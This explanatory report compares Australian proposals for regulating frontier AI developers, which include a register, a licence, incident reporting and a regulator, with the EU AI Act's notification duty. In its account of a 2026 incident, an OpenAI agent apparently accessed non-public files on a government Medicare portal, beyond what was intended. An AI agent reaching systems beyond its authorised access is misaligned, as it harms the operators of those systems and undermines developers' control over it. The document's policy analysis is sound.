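# An Australian register or regulator for frontier AI models, compared with registration duties elsewhere

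## Frontier models, registers and the incident that prompted the plan

A register of frontier AI models is an official list on which developers of the most capable AI systems must by law enter their models or themselves. It is one of several ways for a state to find out who is building such systems. Australia began considering how to supervise them in 2026, after an AI agent run by the US company OpenAI got into files on a government health website. On 10 November the Australian Government said that it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies and propose a new regulator to enforce them. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary of the announcement by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists six duties, which do not include registration or licensing. A regulator can work with a register, a licence or neither.

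### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, summarise a contract and look up hospital statistics. The Australian Government, quoted by Piper Alderman, calls frontier models "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability".

That description is fair, but it would make a poor legal test because two officials could apply it to the same model and disagree, and a developer could not tell from it whether the law covers its product. The frontier also moves, so a model that fits the wording in 2026 may be well behind it by 2028 even if its code is unchanged, and somebody would then have to decide whether the duties lapse. Piper Alderman notes that the government has not yet set any thresholds.

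Legislators who want something countable have often turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A rule of thumb gives the size of the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, each a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations for each parameter on each token. Running the token through the model takes 2 operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more. For models that use only some of their parameters on any given token, the rule counts only the active ones.

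The result is an estimate that leaves out some of the compute used to handle long texts. It also works poorly for the later stages of training, in which a model practises on tasks and generates much of its own material. Regulators have trouble checking the estimate because many developers keep their parameter and token counts secret, so a compute threshold depends heavily on what developers choose or are required to declare.

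Two invented models make it easier to see what a given rule would require in practice.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 500 billion | 200 billion |
| Training tokens | 60 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Developer's annual turnover | 2 billion | 100 million |
| Supply to Australia | Sold from servers abroad | Sold from servers abroad |

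The calculation for Model A is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13). Its developer is a US company. Turnover is in the currency of the law under discussion, so 2 billion means euros under a European rule and US dollars under an American one. This is artificial, but it avoids exchange rates. Model A took five times as much compute as Model B, and its developer has twenty times the turnover, so a rule based on compute can easily sort the two differently from a rule based on turnover. Both developers sell from abroad, so an Australian regulator might find that neither has an office, server or employee within its reach.

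### Notification, register and licence

A notification duty requires a developer to tell an authority that a model exists or has met some threshold. The duty gives the state only information and does not require anyone's approval, so a developer that sends its notice on Monday can release the model on Tuesday.

A register turns such notices into an official list, public or confidential, in which the law requires companies to enter their models. The list may hold much the same information as the notices, but it lets an official look up which companies are on it and notice which are missing. If the list is public, a hospital thinking of buying Model B can do the same. A register alone cannot stop a release, although a law can punish a company for supplying a model that it has not entered.

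A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before it trains, releases or supplies a model, and that the authority can refuse or withdraw. The state can refuse in advance only under a licence, and to do so sensibly the authority needs staff who can judge the model. A "register" is also a licence if its keeper may reject an application on the merits of the model and it is unlawful to supply a model without an entry.

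A register could list either developers or models. A register of developers would hold one entry for the company behind Model A, however many models it builds, with its legal name, its address and a person who answers for it. Such an entry stays accurate for years. A register of models needs a new entry for each model, with details such as training compute and release date, and the law has to say when an updated version becomes a new model. It gives the regulator far more information about the product, but it covers only models that have reached the stage that triggers an entry, while a developer is listed from the start and stays listed between products. The Medicare incident shows why that difference could matter.

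### The Medicare portal incident

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian eastern time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running to research public spending on medicine reached non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a site where researchers look up aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking its own actions, such as opening web pages and running programs. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, gives this date and hour, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Parliament. Other reports give 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in California.

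The harm seems to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, called the impact relatively minor. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that outside security researchers questioned whether the agent had needed to break in, and that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

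Ministers were angry mostly about the delay. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 2.42 am on 10 September. Agence France-Presse, in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), called the address a generic inbox that staff check only once a day. Documents in Information Age's timeline identify it more exactly as a mailbox for public reports of security weaknesses, so the email did go somewhere relevant.

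Staff opened it on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September described the incident as low in impact and without regulatory implications. The Prime Minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September. The Australian AI Safety Institute, the technical body in the federal industry department that tests and advises on AI, heard the same day, but only after someone in the minister's office had texted Services Australia to ask whether it had involved the Institute, which it had not. The government announced a regulator less than eight weeks after the 18 September briefing.

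Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident from New York on 24 September, Australian time. He said he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

OpenAI gave its fullest public explanation on 6 October, when Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, appeared before the Joint Select Committee, the federal parliamentary committee on AI. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had since learned to tell them even when its information was partial. He conceded that the response "was not good enough", Information Age reported. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This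 matters for the design of a reporting duty because the state would have been relying on the company both to detect the breach and to disclose it.

Altman met Marles in early September without mentioning the breach. Kwon said that Altman did not know of it then, although others in the company did, so a minister's contact with a chief executive is evidently no substitute for a reporting channel. OpenAI also had no rule to follow. "We were trying to come up with a standard to apply," Kwon told the committee, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying the authorities was at their own discretion, and said that they would welcome a legal duty. That support is easy to give before anyone has drafted a deadline or a penalty, but it makes it harder for either company to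 oppose the principle later.

The number of websites involved remains unsettled, and outsiders cannot determine it because the logs are unpublished. In September Marles said that the agent's dealings with three other sites appeared to be entirely normal and to have involved only public information. Information Age, reporting on the October hearing, said OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state sites. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, counts four sites, the Medicare portal and three others.

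### Whether anyone broke the law

In September Albanese said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. Marles told reporters that the incident "definitely does raise questions" about a breach of the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But government sources told the Australian broadcaster ABC that, on a first look, a breach of Australian law was unlikely, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

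The police later told a parliamentary inquiry in writing that they had begun no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The only source for that answer is HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which deserves some caution because it is a partly AI-generated rewrite of other outlets' stories. The article also states flatly that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of a formal report does not establish that. The Associated Press, in a report of 10 November carried by Boston 25 News, said only that it was not clear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

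HeadTopics reports Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke as saying that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was loaded. That argument could matter because offences of unauthorised access usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI says its models took actions that the company did not intend. A register would not resolve this problem, because it records who built a model but does not determine whose state of mind counts when the model acts.

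### What a register would have changed

A register would have given the government a developer's name and a contact. Officials already knew that the developer was OpenAI, and the Signals Directorate contacted the company's Australian team on 16 September, the day after the directorate first heard of the incident. Reaching the security team in San Francisco took longer. On 17 September officials were still arranging a call with that team for 22 September. A registered security contact might have allowed an earlier call. A register would help more with the developer of Model B, a small foreign firm that officials may never have dealt with.

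The delay has three parts, and a register does little to shorten any of them. Up to 54 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's record of it. A duty to report incidents would not have shortened this period if the clock started only when the company found out, but closer monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia might have. At least 29 more days passed before the email. A reporting deadline would directly address this part, for which OpenAI has the weakest excuse. According to ITPro, OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts", whereas Anthropic's head of safeguards told the committee that his company would notify Australian authorities within days. The last nine days passed inside the government, between the email's arrival and the news reaching the Prime Minister's office and the Institute. A register could help here if registration came with an official address for reports,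 staffed by people who know whom to alert.

A register of models faces a harder problem with timing, because one limited to released models would have had no entry for the model behind the agent. Agence France-Presse described that model as a prototype still in training, while OpenAI spoke of "an internal evaluation". Both can be true, since developers test models while training them, and on either account the model was not on sale. Information Age's timeline adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

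The law could instead require developers to register a model when training begins, or when training compute passes a set figure. Australia would then be asking a foreign company to declare a model that it had not yet offered to Australian customers and might never offer. A register of developers partly avoids this problem. OpenAI already had other models on the market and a team in Australia, so a list of companies supplying frontier models there could have included it in June. A reporting duty on the company could then have covered whatever its unreleased models did. A licence required only at release would also have missed the agent.

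## What has been proposed for Australia

Since September 2024, the federal government and two parliamentary committees have produced eight sets of proposals that would affect developers of frontier models. Most would impose duties. The government did not promise to propose a dedicated regulator until November 2026, and the only licence a committee has recommended is for data centres and similar facilities. Published accounts of the eight sets describe no register of models.

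| Date | Proposal | What it would create |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Paper on mandatory guardrails | Duties for high-risk AI |
| November 2024 | Senate committee's report | A single AI law whose duties extend to general-purpose models |
| December 2025 | National AI Plan | No general AI law, only targeted changes to existing ones |
| July 2026 | Australian AI Standards | Duties, mostly for large data centres |
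| October 2026 | Joint Select Committee's letter | Duties for frontier developers |
| November 2026 | Ministers' announcement | Six duties and a regulator |
| November 2026 | Rapid review | A reporting duty and possible criminal offences |
| November 2026 | Joint Select Committee's final report | Duties, and a licence for AI infrastructure |

### The guardrails of 2024

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, published a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The guardrails would be duties on organisations that develop or use AI systems. The public had four weeks to comment, until 4 October (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The paper defined high-risk AI and set out ten guardrails and three options for making them law, according to *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk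 settings* (2024), a notice from AMTIL, a manufacturing industry body.

The options differed in how much new law Parliament would have to write. Option 1 would have added the guardrails to existing laws, one field at a time. Option 2 would have defined them once in a framework law and amended existing laws to match. Option 3 was a single new AI law for the whole economy. The first two would have left enforcement largely to existing agencies, but the third would have needed someone to administer the new law, so the choice was partly about whether to have an AI regulator.

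Bill Simpson-Young, who runs the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research body, belonged to the temporary expert group that the government consulted on its mandatory AI guardrails paper. The institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* lists the paper's contents as a definition, ten guardrails and ways to enforce them. The list does not include a register or licence.

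Two months later, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence backed Option 3. It made 13 recommendations, and ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft* quotes the main ones. The first was for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI". The committee also wanted the law to list high-risk uses and to name general-purpose models in that list, including large language models such as those behind ChatGPT.

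The committee's reasons, which TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* quotes, were mostly about the companies. It complained of secrecy about the models, market power, a record of avoiding accountability, theft of copyrighted work, scraping of personal data and evasive answers to its own questions. It also mentioned the breadth and scale of what the models might do in Australia. It concluded that developers of such models should meet higher standards of testing, transparency and accountability than the makers of lower-risk systems.

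This proposal would have listed all general-purpose models as high-risk without needing a compute threshold, so it would have covered Model A, Model B and many far smaller models. The government's plan of November 2026 is narrower and is limited to companies at the frontier.

In their *Dissenting report*, Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds called the governance of AI one of the century's greatest policy challenges. They wanted any framework to protect cyber security, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions without hindering the opportunities AI offers.

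### The National AI Plan

The government set the guardrails aside in its National AI Plan of December 2025. It argued that Australia already had strong protections against many of the risks, but that regulation had to keep pace with the technology. It would therefore keep checking whether existing laws were adequate and take "targeted action against specific harms" (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Keep Australians safe*). The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had recommended in 2025 that ministers pause the guardrails until reviews had shown where existing law fell short, and treat AI-specific rules as a last resort.

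AMTIL cites an estimate by the Tech Council, a lobby group for technology companies, that generative AI alone could add $45 billion to $115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030.

On 25 November 2025 the government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute, a technical body that campaigners had wanted since 2023. Greg Sadler, who heads the advocacy group Good Ancestors, welcomed it in EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025). According to the release, hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens had asked in March 2025 for an institute and for guardrails on high-risk AI. The announcement met the first of these requests. The Business Council of Australia had also supported an institute, perhaps because a body that only tests and advises imposes few costs on business.

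Researchers quoted in the release were already worried about the Institute's capacity. Alexander Saeri of the University of Queensland said it would need money for scarce staff and for the computing resources to examine frontier systems. According to the release, the British equivalent has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. A regulator that relies on the Institute for its expertise will be limited by any shortage there.

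The Australian Government (2026) formally replied to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the final report, and compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The comparison fits the plan's approach, which leaves AI mostly to the laws that already govern each field.

### The turn to mandatory standards

Three months later ministers changed course, though at first mainly on data centres. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised Australian Standards for AI with legal force. Large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their demand when the grid needed it and use water efficiently. They also set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with immediate effect, to speed up the work. The Office coordinates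 policy and is not a regulator.

*From Principles to Power Points*, a commentary by the law firm Clayton Utz, dates the announcement to 15 July and describes the change in legal status as its most important part. The "expectations" for data centres that the government issued in March 2026 were only guidance, and it now intended to make such rules binding.

The July release says little about the safety of models. Albanese and colleagues promised a single framework for "large data centres and AI training" and listed safety among its requirements, after energy and water. On 20 July the government followed with its consumer safety priorities. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists them as a digital duty of care, privacy, safety at work, consumer protection and automated decisions by federal agencies. These mostly concern harms that arise when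 someone uses AI, and different ministers were to deal with them. For example, the Attorney-General's Department describes work on surveillance pricing in shops under a Treasury minister. The department also says that the Institute had by then begun safety tests of frontier systems.

The government recognised frontier risks as a separate category. In a speech summarised by the law firm Maddocks, the Assistant Minister distinguished everyday harms from "structurally novel" ones, such as autonomous systems that pursue goals nobody intended. He announced no law reform for the novel risks and repeated that existing regulators would handle AI in their own sectors. Another law firm, Lander & Rogers, concluded that regulation was back on the agenda in a more targeted form than the guardrails of 2024.

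Two months before the public learned of the Medicare portal incident, the government had a plan for binding AI standards but had announced no specific duties for frontier developers. It seems to have added those duties to an already planned bill because of the incident.

### A call for licences, and the committee's letter

Parliament had also begun a review before the news broke. Baker McKenzie reports that both houses appointed the Joint Select Committee on 20 August 2026 to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and whether existing law is adequate.

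The unions went further than the government in September. Melissa Donnelly, who had just become secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union body, called for licensing and an effective regulator on behalf of the whole union movement. Her article, *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control* (Donnelly, 2026), appeared on 17 September, a week before Albanese disclosed the incident. A call for licensing could mean licensing models, the companies that build them or the businesses that use them, and each would need a different regulator.

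The Joint Select Committee sent the Prime Minister its early advice in a letter dated 12 October. Jo Briskey, its Labor chair, and Jonno Duniam, its Liberal deputy chair, both signed. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, a Ukrainian outlet's summary of an ABC report, gives the main points on frontier AI:

- Independent experts should audit the safety of leading AI companies, with access to company systems, and report the risks they find to the government.
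- Developers that deploy frontier models or autonomous agents in Australia should track incidents and report them promptly, to clear deadlines.
- Companies that train frontier models in Australia should have to give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to new ones.
- The government should monitor the risk that someone uses AI to develop biological weapons, and should immediately review how it protects its own data.

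The third point comes closest to a licence. The committee framed early access as a condition of training in Australia, which a government could enforce by refusing permission to train. It could also enforce the condition through a contract or a fine, without a licence. Either way, the condition would not cover Model A or Model B as long as their developers train them abroad.

Senator David Pocock, an independent on the committee, objected that the Prime Minister's office had checked a draft of the letter before the committee sent it. The Australian Associated Press (AAP) saw the marked-up copy, in which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Pocock said he feared that the committee's work was serving a political purpose. Briskey and Duniam insisted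 that the committee was working independently, and Briskey said its members had reached consensus on the letter, although not all of them agreed with the overall approach.

The markings show that the adviser read and commented on the draft, but not that the committee changed any recommendation as a result. Ministers later described their November plan as aligned with the committee's recommendations, and Piper Alderman finds that each of the six duties reflects something in the letter. If the Prime Minister's office had already commented on that letter, the match is weaker evidence that Parliament reached the same view independently.

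### The announcement of 10 November

Four ministers, including the Prime Minister, announced the frontier duties on 10 November. As Piper Alderman sets them out, a frontier AI company would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage the serious risks of its models;
- let independent evaluators examine those models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
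- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The first duty covers development, so it could apply to an unreleased model such as the one behind the Medicare incident. The fourth requires companies to report incidents, but a company could comply for years without telling the government what models it has. Under the fifth, each company would publish a document on how it handles risk, which need not cover any particular model. The sixth is the hardest to assess because its effect depends on who has the power to set the standards. It could be a routine clause on updates, or it could let a regulator write new obligations without going back to Parliament.

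The protections would "apply to all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia", the ministers said in a joint statement quoted by the technology news site iTnews. The statement describes penalties for companies that fail to comply, but no requirement to seek permission before operating. On this account, the developer of Model A could start selling to Australians whenever it chose, and would face the regulator only if it broke a rule.

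The ministers said they would propose a "targeted regulator for AI safety" with "significant penalties" to enforce. It would work with the Institute, but descriptions of the Institute's role differ. According to the joint statement, the Institute would provide technical expertise and oversight as global standards evolve. Information Age reports that officials said the Institute would carry out the independent assessments of models itself. If so, a body inside the industry department would produce much of the evidence on which the regulator acts.

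The plan also lacks a register, so a regulator would have to find the companies it regulates or rely on them to come forward.

Albanese called Australia "a first mover in this space", according to The Straits Times. That seems overstated, since the European Union already requires developers to notify it of their largest models.

### The rapid review

On the same day, the government released the 18 recommendations of its rapid review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, but withheld the full report, including the findings behind them. Albanese suggested that the reason was national security, Information Age reports.

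The reviewers' recommendation closest to a filing duty was that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within set times. This would cover misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that a model's developer did not intend, as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. Piper Alderman observes that such a duty would go well beyond ordinary data breach laws, because a company might have to report an agent that escaped its controls even if the agent took no personal data. Recommendation 4 was to explore legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and weaknesses.

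According to Information Age, the reviewers also proposed looking at criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed. The new offence would address the doubt over whether existing offences apply to the Medicare incident.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations and said that work on them had begun. Several of the published recommendations ask it only to "consider" or "explore" something, so accepting them does not commit it to a particular change. For example, a minister could fully carry out the recommendation on criminal law and still decide against any new offence.

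It's unclear whether the review proposed the regulator. *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*, a German-language agency report on cash.ch, includes it among the review's 18 recommendations. Piper Alderman and Information Age treat it as part of the ministers' separate announcement. Their account is more likely to be right because both describe the two documents in more detail.

Some of the work concerns weaknesses in the government's own systems. A rule for AI developers would not have fixed those in the Medicare portal. iTnews reports that the Department of Home Affairs has ordered a stocktake of systems across government by March 2027 to find weak configurations that AI agents could exploit.

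### The committee's final report and the infrastructure licence

The Joint Select Committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, makes 46 recommendations. The first six deal mainly with frontier AI, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee wants a "proportionate, risk-based framework" with penalties, as well as a standing parliamentary committee on AI and more money for the Institute. Frontier labs would have to monitor risks actively, report incidents by clear deadlines and accept independent evaluation and audit. The committee envisages evaluators working inside labs and protection for the information companies must report.

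One suggestion is that a lab that trains its models offshore could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. For Model A, this might mean that Australia accepts a British or American evaluation instead of running its own. That would save the Institute much work, but Australia would depend on foreign bodies having the access and independence that Australian law requires.

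Only Recommendation 25 proposes a licence, which would enforce national standards on power, water and location for large data centres and similar facilities. The committee left open who would need a licence, who would issue it and how it would fit with state and local planning approvals. The licence would apply to the facility and its operator. A company that lost its data centre licence could still sell access to its models from servers overseas, and a company with no Australian data centre would not need a licence at all.

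Other recommendations would give Australian agencies early access when frontier training takes place in Australia, and call for a review of safeguards on data transfers abroad. Recommendations 31 to 38 cover copyright and training data. Under recommendation 37, developers that train models in Australia might "disclose, summarise or keep auditable records" of the data they used. If the government chose disclosure to a public body, this would be a filing duty about models, but only for those trained in Australia.

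The word "licence" is easy to misread in these documents because Australian politicians use it for at least three other things. The committee's copyright chapter is about licensing deals, in which a developer pays a publisher or musician for their work. Recommendation 25 uses the word for facilities. Albanese and his ministers also often speak of "social licence", meaning public acceptance, which no authority issues. In July, Andrew Charlton, the Assistant Minister for technology, promised a "clear and enforceable social licence for AI" but didn't explain how it would be enforced.

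Pocock wrote a dissenting report of almost 300 numbered paragraphs. Piper Alderman covers only his views on copyright, which are stricter than the majority's. He wants AI companies to be responsible for asking permission before they use creative work, and rejects schemes in which creators must opt out. He would leave copyright law unchanged for three years while the authorities enforce existing protections. These views don't show what he thinks of a regulator or a register for frontier models.

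### What the government has left open

Ministers have announced policy but published no draft bill. Albanese said the government was still writing the legislation, which would include the regulator (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*).

The reported dates conflict partly because they refer to different steps. In July Albanese and colleagues expected the standards "to be legislated early next year", which suggests passage through Parliament. In October UA.News, relying on the ABC, reported an aim to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, which is consistent with the July statement. After the November announcement, Information Age expected further details by the end of 2026 and a bill in 2027, while cash.ch expected the bill to reach Parliament in early 2027. On 1 December Information Age still referred to legislation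 in 2027. Introduction has probably slipped by some months. If the government keeps to its original date for passage, Parliament will have little time to examine the bill. Nobody has said when the duties would begin.

The definition of a frontier AI company is the largest gap. Piper Alderman lists training compute, capability and revenue among the possible tests. The government also has to decide what makes a risk "serious", what counts as an incident and what "rapidly" means. It hasn't said how far independent evaluators could examine a company's proprietary models, or whether directors and senior managers could be penalised personally.

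Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI, told AAP that the digital duty of care bill might serve as a benchmark for the size of those penalties. The bill, which Parliament was debating in November, would fine social media companies up to $109.2 million for failing to protect users from harmful content. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) contrasts this with European data protection law, under which fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's global revenue. Labor has so far been unwilling to base penalties for social media companies on global revenue.

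A fixed cap of $109.2 million equals 4 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $2.73 billion a year. For smaller companies, the fixed cap allows a larger penalty than the percentage rule. The developer of Model A, with 2 billion in turnover, would face at most 80 million under the percentage rule, and the developer of Model B at most 4 million. The fixed cap is more than Model B's developer earns in a year. Above $2.73 billion, the percentage rule allows the larger penalty, and the gap grows with revenue. A fixed cap is therefore weakest against the largest American labs, which is a drawback if they are Australia's main targets.

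### Reactions

Unions were the strongest supporters. The ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* endorsed both the mandatory protections and a dedicated body to enforce them. The announcement gave unions the regulator that Donnelly had asked for in September, but it did not include licences for models.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, was more sceptical that the plan could be delivered. It wants the government to set capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" asked its chief executive, Prins Ralson. The question is a good one, because few people have the skills and AI companies pay them well. The society also has an interest in the answer, since its members would presumably fill some of the posts.

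The Australian Academy of Science welcomed the committee's final report but thought it fell short on public computing infrastructure and how to pay for it. The Academy's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposes funding research computing through a 2.5 per cent levy on the revenue of AI companies, large cloud providers and data centre operators. The levy would have a side effect for regulation, because the government would need a list of the companies that owe it to collect it.

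OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches. Their support makes such a duty somewhat easier for the government to defend, but the government also wants their investment. Information Age reports that the government hopes companies will train models in Australia because it believes this would give the authorities more "access and influence". Shen told The Queenslander that low penalties would look like a slap on the wrist, but very high ones might drive away investment. She added that AI companies could abandon a market as small as Australia more easily than a large one.

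Duniam's position is a partial shift for the Opposition since 2024, when the Coalition senators declined to join the majority. He signed the October letter, which asked for audits and reporting deadlines, and warned that the government had limited time to stop big tech or foreign powers from dictating Australia's terms, according to The Queenslander. He signed four weeks before ministers announced the regulator, so his signature does not commit the Coalition to voting for one.

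## How the European Union makes developers notify their models

Unlike Australia's plan, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of any general-purpose model that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, a part of the Commission, receives the notices. The duty does not require developers to obtain a licence, but the Commission must also publish a list of the models, which brings the scheme close to a register.

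The duty falls on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It applies wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model.

### When the duty arises

Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is contested, and Model A and Model B both exceed it.

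The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the article as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives the provider at most two weeks to send its notice, starting from the day the model meets the condition or the day "it becomes known that it will be met".

That second date usually comes before training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a provider has to plan a large training run and reserve computing capacity for it, so it can estimate the total compute in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify. Otherwise, it must track its compute and notify later if the total is going to pass the threshold. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces the Act based on its own reading.

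Article 52 and the guidelines do not quite match. Article 52 requires developers to give notice of any model with high-impact capabilities, however it acquired them. The guidelines require notice only when a model passes the compute threshold or when a developer makes a large enough modification to a model that already has such capabilities. A developer who trains a model below the threshold that equals the market leaders could therefore follow the guidelines and send no notice, although a strict reading of Article 52 would require one within two weeks.

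The guidelines also define when an updated version counts as a new model. A model begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities, and any later work on it by the same provider counts as further development of the same model. A version with much stronger hacking skills would therefore seem to need no second notice if it came from the same run. Providers file fewer notices as a result, but the authority has to learn about the stronger version in some other way.

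A company that trains a model purely for its own use may never have to notify the Commission, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On the Commission's reading, a company that intends to sell the model in the EU must still notify before training. Whether OpenAI had to notify the Commission of the prototype behind the Medicare incident would probably have depended on its plans to sell the prototype, or something built from it, in Europe.

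### What the notice contains

The notice can be very short. The provider has to show that the model meets the condition. In a notice based on compute, it does this by giving an estimate to two significant figures and explaining the method. For Model A, the figure 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and a page or two of explanation might be enough. Article 52 does not require a security contact, a planned release date or a description of what the model can do.

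Providers file notifications through EU SEND, a secure platform that also takes incident reports and requests for reassessment, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The dates below come from an invented example in which Model A trains for 90 days at a steady 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day and its developer has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

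| Date | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Developer completes its compute plan | The two weeks begin |
| 25 January | Last day for the notice | Developer files its estimate, with any objections |
| 1 February | Training begins | The model's life begins, in the Commission's sense |
| 6 February | Compute passes 10^25 FLOP | The duties for systemic-risk models apply |
| 2 May | Main training run ends | Testing and risk reduction continue |
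| 1 September | Sales begin in the EU | Developer must already have an EU representative and a model report |

If the duty arose only when a model crossed the threshold, the developer could wait until 20 February to file. The forward-looking rule makes the deadline 26 days earlier and, more usefully, puts it before training starts.

The duty to appoint a representative applies much later than the duty to notify. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative established in the Union before it places a model on the market. Model A's US developer might therefore have to notify the Commission in January while having nobody in Europe to answer questions about it.

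### How a developer can object

Article 52 lets a provider argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises the provider to add details such as the model's architecture, parameter count, training data and expected use of tools. A developer that objects therefore discloses far more than one that only notifies.

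A developer's most natural objection is that its model is not among the most advanced. That standard changes as the field advances, and the Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. Model A, at eighteen times the threshold, would have a weak case. Model B, at 3.6 times, might have a good case if its test results were well below those of the leading models.

A provider may also concede that its model is highly capable and argue that it still poses no systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) gives this argument some legal support. It reads Article 51 as requiring both high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, which the Act defines separately as a large-scale effect on the EU market, public health, safety, rights or society. But the Commission will not accept an argument based on safeguards. In its view, a developer that promises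 to filter out dangerous requests still has a risky model, and can offer the filters only as part of its later duty to reduce the risk.

Objecting does not suspend any duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft and hear its response. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may still bring the model back into the class on other grounds.

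### How the Commission can designate a model

The Commission can also designate a model without waiting for a notice, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which as adopted in 2024 include a model's size, training data, test results, reach among businesses and number of users. Only one criterion concerns compute. The annex also refers to autonomy and access to tools, so a model could qualify partly because it works well as an agent. The Commission's help desk for the Act says that the existing definitions cover agents, although agents are not a separate legal category.

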